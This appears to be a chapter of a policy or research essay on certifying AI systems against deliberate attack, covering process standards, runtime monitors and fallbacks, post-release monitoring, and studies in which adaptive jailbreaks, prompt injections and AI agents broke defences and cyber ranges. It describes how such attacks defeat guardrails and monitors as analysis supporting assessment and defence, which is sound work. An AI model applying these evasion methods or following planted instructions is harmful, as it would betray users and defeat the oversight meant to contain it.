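The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Harvard policy proposal, was an early attempt to use process requirements against deliberate attacks. It argued that these attacks exploit limitations in how models learn, which nobody at the time could fix the way programmers fix a bug. It therefore proposed that regulators require precautions, much as the payment industry requires them of companies that handle card data. Compliance would be compulsory for government systems and high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere.

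Before building a system, an organisation would carry out a "suitability test". It would consider the system's value, how easy an attack would be, the damage an attack could do, what would be lost by going without AI, and the alternatives. A filter for extremist posts would probably pass, because an attacker can at worst make it useless, which leaves the social network no worse off than without one, and human moderators could not check so many posts. The organisation would then examine how an attacker might have tampered with its data, protect its data and models as carefully as passwords, watch for intruders and plan its response to an attack. Regulators might treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had made an honest effort.

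Many of these precautions are sensible, but a company can take all of them without learning whether an attack would succeed. In an example from the proposal, an air force trains a model to recognise enemy aircraft by their radar signatures and keeps the data perfectly secret. The enemy can still measure its own aircraft, build a similar data set and use it to prepare an attack.

More recent schemes do not necessarily give security more attention. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX from 38 laws, standards and other documents. Applicants can meet its objectives through suitable processes, documents or technical tests. Of the 139 objectives, 62 concern human oversight and five concern cybersecurity, although these counts are only a rough guide to importance and the scheme is still growing.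 Forster and colleagues also found that researchers had developed the common toolboxes for testing robustness largely without reference to certification, so it is unclear how well these tools can show compliance.

### Good processes and fragile models

The main objection to all these approaches is that a developer can follow every step and still produce a fragile model. Following a steam sterilisation procedure is evidence that an instrument is sterile because microbiologists have measured how quickly steam kills bacteria. Nobody has measured how much auditing a model's labels or keeping a complete development log improves its robustness. Researchers regularly find adversarial examples for models that competent people trained on clean, well-documented data.

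DO-178C is open to a similar objection, but it has decades of airline service behind it. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers, regulators and other experts developed such standards gradually and by consensus, and they want standards for machine learning developed the same way. Learning assurance has no comparable service record yet, so an assessor has less reason to infer a good product from a good process.

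Defenders reply that an assessor cannot interpret test results without evidence about the process. In its paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. For example, a test report does not show how many models the developer tried. If the developer tried 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent and with independent results, the chance that at least one would get at least 188 of 200 test pictures right is about 48 per cent. The report for the best model would look the same as the report for a single model tested once, and the assessor would need the development log to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the chest X-ray scores did not show how the researchers had split the images.

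The reply is convincing, but it justifies process evidence only when tests accompany it. EASA's learning assurance requires both, so the objection largely doesn't apply to it. The objection applies much more strongly to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which a company can earn without showing the auditors any robustness results. Even together, process evidence and tests provide little assurance against attackers if the tests are weak, because a complete and honest record of a weak attack is no evidence that the system would resist a stronger one.

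## Limiting and monitoring the system instead of relying on a certificate

Another approach is to assume that the model will eventually fail, despite careful design and testing, and to limit the harm. Engineers can build a simple component that overrides the model while it runs, or operators can keep testing, monitoring and repairing the product after release. Either way, an assessor no longer has to vouch for everything the model might do.

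### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

Engineers call the first method runtime assurance. Most versions follow the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described as using simplicity to control complexity. In an aircraft, for example, a learned autopilot that performs well but hasn't been verified normally does the flying. A runtime monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second. If the aircraft comes too close to a set limit, a switch hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The backup may fly much less well than the learned autopilot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup needs only a verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

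The monitor has to act before the limit is reached. Suppose a drone must never fly below 50 metres and descends at no more than 10 metres per second. The monitor and switch need up to one second to react, so the drone may lose 10 metres before the backup takes over. The backup then slows the descent by 2 metres per second every second, so stopping takes another 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres. The monitor must therefore intervene at 85 metres. This threshold is safe only if the assumptions hold. If a downdraught makes the drone sink at 15 metres per second, intervening at 85 metres stops the descent at an altitude of about 14 metres.

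*ASTM F3269* describes how a standard for unmanned aircraft applies this design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues wrote the paper while the standard's second edition was in draft. ASTM (2021), a US-based standards organisation, published that edition in November 2021. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the model's job requires. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, all three must meet the strictest level, but the autopilot need not. The designer then checks that, in every condition where the model is supposed to operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid the model to operate there.

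One example in the standard, from a software specialist at the US aviation regulator, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. EASA's learning assurance would rule out such a component, but in this example a certified backup limits it, and the pilot can disengage it or take the controls. In another example, a German cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over a populated place.

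Runtime assurance works best when a simple instrument can measure how close the danger is. An altimeter measures height, but no simple instrument can determine whether a picture contains a runway. A monitor for the runway detector could compare the reported position with a map and satellite navigation. It would reject a runway reported in the middle of a lake but would not detect a lorry parked on a real runway. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

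The system also needs a safe state to fall back on. Pilots who lose the runway detector can abandon the landing and try again. A company that loses confidence in its malware detector has no equally good option, because blocking every file stops work and allowing every file removes the protection.

Software agents are an intermediate case. Suppose a language model pays a company's invoices. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above €500, whatever prompt led the model to attempt it. An assessor could verify that code thoroughly. But the code cannot distinguish a €400 payment to a supplier from one to a fraudster.

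### When two layers fail together

Extra layers look very effective on paper. If a model and a monitor each miss 1 per cent of all dangerous inputs, multiplying the two rates suggests that together they miss only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent. The multiplication is correct only if the two fail independently, so that the monitor also misses just 1 per cent of the inputs that got past the model. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that careful experiments with separately written programs have repeatedly contradicted this assumption. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of the first program is evidence that the input was hard and that the second program will fail too.

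Suppose 5 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two layers misses 20 per cent of these and none of the others. Each layer then has an overall miss rate of 1 per cent. Even if the layers fail independently on the hard inputs, they both miss 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002 of all inputs, or 0.2 per cent. This is twenty times the 0.01 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

| How the two layers fail | Share of dangerous inputs that get through |
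|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% |
| Mostly on the same hard inputs, as above | 0.2% |
| On exactly the same inputs | 1% |
| On an input that an attacker has found and keeps sending | 100% |

The last row shows why layers that fail independently in ordinary use give little assurance against an attacker. If one input in 10,000 gets past both layers, an attacker who can try 10,000 random inputs has a 63 per cent chance of finding one. A deliberate search is usually faster, especially if the attacker can see which layer blocked each attempt.

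Layers are less likely to fail together if they are of different kinds. Two copies of one model share all its faults. For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A camera and a radar, for example, rarely fail for the same reason. But failures of different layers are still not independent when an attacker has studied both.

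Littlewood and Rushby found a sounder way to multiply. They considered a complex channel A and a monitor B so simple that it may have no dangerous flaw at all. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A second system, hard-wired and much simpler, could also shut the reactor down. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is flawed. Then

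probability that both fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB

A hard demand makes channel A more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether channel B contains a flaw. If the probability that A fails on a demand (pA) is 0.001 and the probability that B contains a flaw (pB) is 0.01, the probability that both channels fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to attacks. If an attacker can always defeat A, pA becomes 1 and the bound rises to pB, which is 1 per cent here. This bound is a thousand times weaker, but it still holds because no input can defeat a monitor that has no flaws. This much confidence in a monitor might be justified for the €500 payment limit, but not for a second language model that screens prompts for the first, because nobody can plausibly claim that such a model has no flaws.

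The bound depends on pA and pB, which assessors do not know exactly. A reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other, for instance if both channels depend on the same mistaken requirement. The monitor also needs correct measurements. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 filtered its angle-of-attack readings with a poor algorithm that had no independent backup. Every extra layer can also stop harmless inputs. If two layers each independently stop 1 per cent of them, together they stop 1.99 per cent.

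### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026, NIST backed continuous monitoring of AI systems, urging developers to abandon "one and done" security. It cited a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (the filters and rules meant to block forbidden requests) can withstand every adversarial prompt.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twelve words", a phrase that seems to name that number in eleven words.

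Vassilev starts with a policy that forbids certain prompts. He considers a checker, a program that examines a proposed proof of a statement and accepts it only if it is valid. For a forbidden prompt x and a whole number n, the statement is:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

The proof then runs as follows.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
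2. Suppose the checker could confirm T for some prompt. We could then write a search program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length. When the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, the search program outputs x and stops.
3. This search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
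4. A program of 10,020 bits would then have output x, although the checker had accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm T for any prompt once n is large enough.

The checker therefore cannot establish some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system release harmful information.

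### From the theorem to the advice

That conclusion does not follow. T is a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy, which does not require knowing whether T is true. Vassilev's first example of an unprovable truth is the statement that x is a prompt the policy forbids, but his proof uses T instead.

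If an operator forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", the theorem applies because there are infinitely many such prompts. For many of them, no checker can prove how long the shortest program must be, but a filter that searches for the word still catches every forbidden prompt. A policy that forbids all prompts is even easier to enforce. The theorem covers both policies, so it cannot show that every policy can be evaded.

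Another difficulty is that the search program must recognise forbidden prompts, because it goes through them one by one. If it can do this reliably, the operator could use the same method as a guardrail. We can repair the proof by searching all possible prompts instead, since Chaitin's argument works for any text, but then the proof has no connection to what the policy forbids.

Vassilev gives a separate theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. In the first of his two cases, programs of n bits or fewer can output every forbidden prompt, so T is false for all of these prompts and a checker is right not to confirm it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but it doesn't, because the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm.

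In the second case, T is true of some prompt, and the argument from the infinite version can work only if n is larger than the search program, which contains the checker. But limiting the length of prompts also limits n. A program can output any text by containing a copy of it, so once n exceeds the longest prompt by a small margin, every prompt has a short enough program and we are back in the first case. The theorem therefore does not cover checkers that are longer than the longest prompt.

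One such checker would be a table with the correct verdict on every possible prompt, but nobody could build it. For a system that accepts a million tokens, or about four million characters, the number of possible prompts has more than five million digits. Vassilev rightly says that the Earth lacks the resources to test them all. This is a good reason to expect that some attacks will escape testing, but it depends on the number of possible prompts and not on Gödel's theorem.

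His remarks on language are more convincing. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters. A written rule captures only part of what the operator wants to prevent, so a prompt that breaks no rule may still lead to harm. This argument is informal, but it concerns the right question, and the record of broken defences supports it.

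NIST's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST advises operators to employ teams that try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, update the guardrails against each one found, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev sensibly aims to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford, but he offers no way to measure that cost, so an assessor could not yet certify that an operator has achieved this aim.

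### What no rulebook can certify

The conclusion of a theorem from November 2026 is much more closely connected to its mathematics. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

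Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can certify every safe program and no unsafe one. Suppose a program runs some computation and then opens a vault that must stay locked. The program is safe if and only if the computation never ends. A procedure that certified every safe program and no unsafe one could therefore identify every computation that never ends, which Turing's work rules out.

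One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program of a few lines that tries the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is that no such number exists. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so the safe would stay shut in any feasible test. To certify that the program will never open the safe, somebody would have to prove the conjecture.

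Violations are easier to confirm than safety, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe. The unprovable fact here is a program's safety, whereas in Vassilev's proof it is a program's length.

If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sealed test environment and see what happens. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program. A programmer could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper finishes early enough to leave the program time to do this, its verdict will be wrong.

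Pérez-Acle notes that, despite his theorem, a gatekeeper can still guarantee that nothing forbidden runs, provided it also rejects some safe programs. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, does something like this with eBPF, a system for small extension programs, by admitting only those it can prove safe. A runtime monitor instead blocks the forbidden operation when a program attempts it, so nobody has to predict whether the program will.

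He also measured how often the difficulty arises by chance, using 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none. Hard cases were therefore very rare by chance, but an attacker would write them on purpose.

The theorem still allows a particular product to be certified, because an assessor has to judge only that system and may refuse a certificate whenever the evidence falls short. The theorem does not apply to the runway detector, because the detector performs a fixed number of calculations on each picture and then stops. It matters most for agents that write and run their own code, where it is a good argument for restricting what the code can do.

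### Certificates as snapshots

A certificate also goes out of date, even if the assessor made no mistake. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, interviewed Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University about Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of ordinary IT products. A laboratory evaluates one version of a product, in one configuration, against the vendor's own claims. Bakhtina's team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products and found that, excluding smartcards, about six in ten became public after the certification date.

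This figure means that a buyer who reads only the certificate misses most of the known problems. It is not the probability that a certified product is insecure, and it is partly to be expected, because products stay in use for years after evaluation. Repairing a product creates another difficulty, because the laboratory did not evaluate the repaired version.

Updates cause more trouble for learned models than for conventional software. A programmer who changes one line of a gear warning can use the links between code and requirements to find which tests to repeat. Retraining may change every weight, so no part of the old evidence is clearly unaffected. Even if accuracy rises from 94 to 95 per cent, all of the new model's errors may be on inputs that the old one handled correctly. A company that builds its product on another firm's online model may not know when the model changes.

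NIST's advice makes this conflict worse. Adding a rule after every new attack may make a product safer each week, but its certificate still describes an earlier version. If the operator leaves the product unchanged to preserve the certificate, known weaknesses remain open.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the aviation standard for runtime assurance aims to let developers upgrade the unverified component after certification with as little change to the certificate as possible. The safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, switch and backup, which stay the same. The new model must still operate within the conditions they cover.

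### Approving changes in advance

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A 2022 law lets a maker include a predetermined change control plan, which lists planned changes, in its application. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

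A plan has three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The changes must be specific enough to test and keep the device within its intended use. The maker should keep the test data separate from the training data and tell users what has changed.

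In January 2025 the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the maker to speed up the software, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the model, which becomes 20 per cent faster and performs as well as before in the specified tests, so the maker may release it without a new application. The maker would have to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention that change.

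The assessor approves a procedure and its pass marks before the new model exists. This is stronger than a general promise of good management because every new version has to pass specific tests. But a maker could retrain until one version passes by luck, unless the plan limits the number of attempts or corrects for it.

The time saved could be considerable. The *2025 Year in Review* from Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, counts 295 AI devices that FDA cleared in 2025, with a median time to clearance of 142 days. A developer that releases a new version every four weeks would release five more in that time, so if each version needed its own review, each would be obsolete before FDA cleared it.

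Even so, only 30 of those 295 devices had an authorised plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most makers do not use such plans and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Advance approval suits narrow products whose makers can predict what they will want to change. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because one update may alter its answers on medicine, law and programming, and its developer cannot list those effects beforehand. It is also impossible to describe the repair for an attack that nobody has thought of. A plan could at most specify the tests that every emergency repair must pass.

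### Harms that come before the repair

The main objection to monitoring after release is that it finds some harms only after they have occurred. This applies fully to an operator who learns from incidents, but less to a runtime monitor, which can, for example, act before a drone reaches its height limit.

Suppose a product fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. By the 3/n rule, an operator needs about 300,000 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With a million uses a day, this takes around seven hours. About ten failures occur each day, so if the repair takes a week, about 70 will occur before it is ready. People may accept that from a film recommender but not from a medical pump controller.

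A gradual release reduces the damage. If the operator starts with 1 per cent of the traffic, the system handles 300,000 uses in a month and fails about three times on average. Starting small slows the launch, and even one failure may be too many if it kills someone, releases private records or causes other irreversible harm.

These figures hold only if somebody recognises each failure and knows how to respond. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for NIST in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. They were unsure what to do when they noticed something abnormal, and one asked whether a harm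 could be traced to its cause. Rapid releases from vendors made these problems worse. Detailed logs would help, but they may expose users' private information.

The complaint that monitoring lacks common standards closely resembles the sceptic's complaint about testing before release. Replacing certification with monitoring therefore does not solve the problem. An assessor would still have to judge whether a company's monitoring is good enough, with as little agreement on what counts as a pass as there is for testing.

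Security products are harder to monitor because their failures are less visible. When a runway detector misses a runway, the pilots can usually see the mistake. When a malware detector misses a malicious program, it records a harmless file, and its log looks the same as on a day without attacks. The company using it may discover the error months later, when its data appear for sale, or never. To monitor such a product, the company needs another source of information about attacks, such as investigations of break-ins or planned attacks by its own testers. Without one, a low number of reported failures may only mean that attacks have gone unnoticed.

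## Whether measured robustness survives attackers who adapt

Before a product is released, the usual evidence of how well it resists attack is a robustness score, the share of test attacks it withstood. Certifiers and sceptics disagree about what happens to that score under an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly tested this by attacking defences again after they had scored well.

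### Averages and attackers

Statistical testing measures an average. Schweighofer and colleagues define a model's risk as its expected loss over the inputs that the application domain produces. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, this comes to

average error = Σ p(x) × loss(x), summed over all inputs x

where p(x) is how often the input x turns up in use. An attacker decides which x to send, so p(x) stops mattering. The relevant figure is then

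worst-case error = the largest loss(x) among the inputs that the attacker can send

and this is 1 if even one of those inputs fails.

A malware screener that is right on 99.5 per cent of random files will be wrong every time if an attacker keeps sending one malicious file that gets through. The limit on the damage from distribution shift allows accuracy to fall to zero here, because the distance between ordinary traffic and one repeated file is almost 1.

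Someone who knows nothing about the screener can still get in by persistence. If each try independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Real attackers' attempts are rarely independent. Attackers succeed more often than the table shows if they learn from each failure, and less often if they keep trying variations of one bad idea.

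To show that an attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in n tries, an assessor must show that the success rate per try is below about 0.05/n. By the rule of three, that takes about 60n consecutive failed attacks. For an attacker with 1,000 tries, the assessor would need some 60,000 failed attacks, all as good as the attacker's.

### Image defences that fell on a second test

The first re-tests concerned image classifiers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. Athalye and colleagues kept to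 the limits that each original paper had set on the attacker.

Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the slope of the loss, which an attack program normally follows to find a harmful change. This made the search get stuck, sometimes without the designers intending it. The harmful changes were still there, and a search adapted to the defence found them. Six of the defences failed completely, with accuracy under attack between 0 and 9 per cent, and the seventh failed partly.

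Adversarial training withstood adaptive attacks best. In this method, the developer searches for adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The model kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, when attackers could change each brightness value by up to about 8/255 of its full range. That was well below its accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the attacks did not refute the robustness claimed for it.

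Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a model scored well because the attack was weak, not because the model was robust. One sign is that a one-step search beats a many-step search. Another is that an attacker without the model's weights beats one who has them, and a third is that an attacker who may change a picture without limit sometimes fails. An assessor can check for these easily. ISO's draft standard accepts scores from one-step or many-step searches, so the assessor could ask for both and compare them.

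By 2020 most researchers knew that they had to try adaptive attacks on their own defences, but doing so did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, even though the developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the specific defence.

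These counts show that a developer's own test of a defence, even a sincere one, is poor evidence that the defence will resist an attack by someone else. They are not an estimate of how many defences would fail in general, because researchers may pick the ones they expect to break. This is less of a concern for the 2018 paper, which covered nearly all the relevant defences at one conference.

### Twelve defences for language models

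Defences for language models mainly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read, to make it act against the user's interests.

Most developers of these defences tested them by replaying a fixed list of old attacks or by running a general-purpose search with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve of the defences. They chose the kind of search they thought most likely to defeat each one, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand because automatic graders are easy to fool.

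| Kind of defence | Number tested | How often the adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | More than 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | 4 | More than 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; in every case for the other |

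Most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One of those trained on known attacks let through 2 per cent of the attacks on a standard list but 96 per cent of the adapted attacks. An assessor who had used the standard list would have correctly reported 98 per cent resistance, but the buyer would have learned almost nothing from that figure about how the defence performs against attackers who adapt.

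Secrecy gave some protection. Against one of the hidden checks, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the design was kept secret and 95 per cent when it was fully disclosed. But a certificate that depends on a secret stops being valid once the secret gets out, and the leak may go unnoticed.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. They compared the participants with their automated search on selected scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of these scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An assessor who relied on the search alone would therefore have passed nearly a third of the scenarios that people could break. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but real attackers are numerous too.

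The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly reused each original paper's own test. The more serious limit for a buyer is that they did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They tested whether a well-resourced attacker could get through, but a buyer may also want to know whether an ordinary criminal could.

### A public contest against AI agents

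Larger contests give some idea of how many attempts a successful attack takes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. Participants attacked 22 language models acting as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they tried to make an agent with access to medical records reveal another patient's records. Automatic judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

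Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on these agents, and more than 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of misbehaviour that participants targeted in it, though an assessor who looked only at the average could describe the agents as resisting more than 96 per cent of attacks. If each attack independently had a 3.4 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed.

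The average also combined very different success rates for two routes of attack. Attackers who addressed the agent directly succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1 per cent, so a test of direct chat alone would have missed most of the weakness.

Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per target broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the targets, depending on the model, and ten per target broke close to 100 per cent for most models. Because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked, the replay measures how well those attacks carry over to other models, and is weak evidence of how easily a beginner would find a new one. Carrying over is still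 a problem for certification, because an attack on one company's product may break a rival's product that nobody has attacked yet.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The models date from spring 2025 and companies have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The gap between a low average rate and complete failure in the worst case does not depend on when the models were released.

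### Where a score has held up

The best evidence for the certifiers comes from image classifiers, whose defences have improved. The public ranking RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. In April 2026 the top entry on CIFAR-10 classified 93.68 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.71 per cent under attack. In 2018 the figure under attack was 47 per cent with adversarial training, under nearly the same limit on how much an attack could change each picture.

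The ranking also shows what adaptation does to these scores. Beside the AutoAttack result, it lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced:

| Test set | Entry | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First place | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Second place | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | First place | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Second place | 44.78% | 42.25% |

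CIFAR-100 contains similar pictures in a hundred classes. On both datasets, the runner-up would have ranked first under the standard test, but fell to second under an attack adapted to it. Both times, its developers had added the same extra component to an adversarially trained model. The adapted attack lowered its score by only two or three points, a small loss compared with the collapses of 2018. A standard attack that researchers have spent years trying to beat can evidently produce scores that remain reliable when attackers adapt, at least for well-studied kinds of model.

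The scores hold only under the stated limit on the size of a change. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten models from the ranking, looked at the worst result across several ways of setting that limit, and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points. Even against a model that scores 73.71 per cent under the stated limit, an attacker who can choose among ten random pictures has about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work.

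Progress may also have slowed. The leading CIFAR-10 entry dates from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (2026) found no later entry among the 98 robust models ranked under this limit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial training as robust in experiments but hard to scale to large models, harmful to ordinary accuracy and weak against kinds of attack not used in training. Mathematical guarantees of robustness hold even when attackers adapt, but certified accuracy at this limit is far below 73.71 per cent.

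### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues believed that adaptive attacks need an expert. If they do, experts' time limits how many products attackers can break. Recent tests of AI agents have weakened the assumption that an expert is needed, mainly in conventional computer security.

AISI measures how well AI models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range with a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of these simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, succeeded in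 every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. Twelve successes out of twelve support, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent. The median run took much longer than the five hours in that headline. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the figures from AISI's technical report:

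| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI gave the models only the objective. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools. This is close to the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues said nobody could automate.

A misconfigured router in the test network let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. They therefore started from a better position than AISI had intended, and their success does not show that they could have broken in from the position it had planned. Still, the models used an unintended weakness in a network that a security company had helped to build and whose design Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review.

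Zorz lists further reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI responded to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked patches issued since September. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

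Other tests support the same conclusion. Irregular, a firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 security challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) reported newly discovered flaws in connected devices.

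None of these tests measures the cost of fooling a learned model, and skill at breaking into a network with a misconfigured router may not carry over to exploiting a classifier's blind spot. There is some direct evidence, since one of the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 used a language model to propose new attacks and learn from the results. Agents have become much more capable since then, so they have probably also made adaptive attacks on learned products cheaper, though these tests do not prove it.

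Assessors can use the same agents, which should make testing before certification cheaper and more thorough. But they can test only with the models that exist at the time. An assessor who had tested the Zero Energy network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no successful attack. With the next model, every completed run against the same network succeeded.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders concede that a determined attacker will eventually get through, but say this is true of any security measure. They would judge safeguards by how much effort it takes to break them, and they can point to improvement on that measure. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also re-tests each model against jailbreaks found earlier and runs new automated attacks on it.

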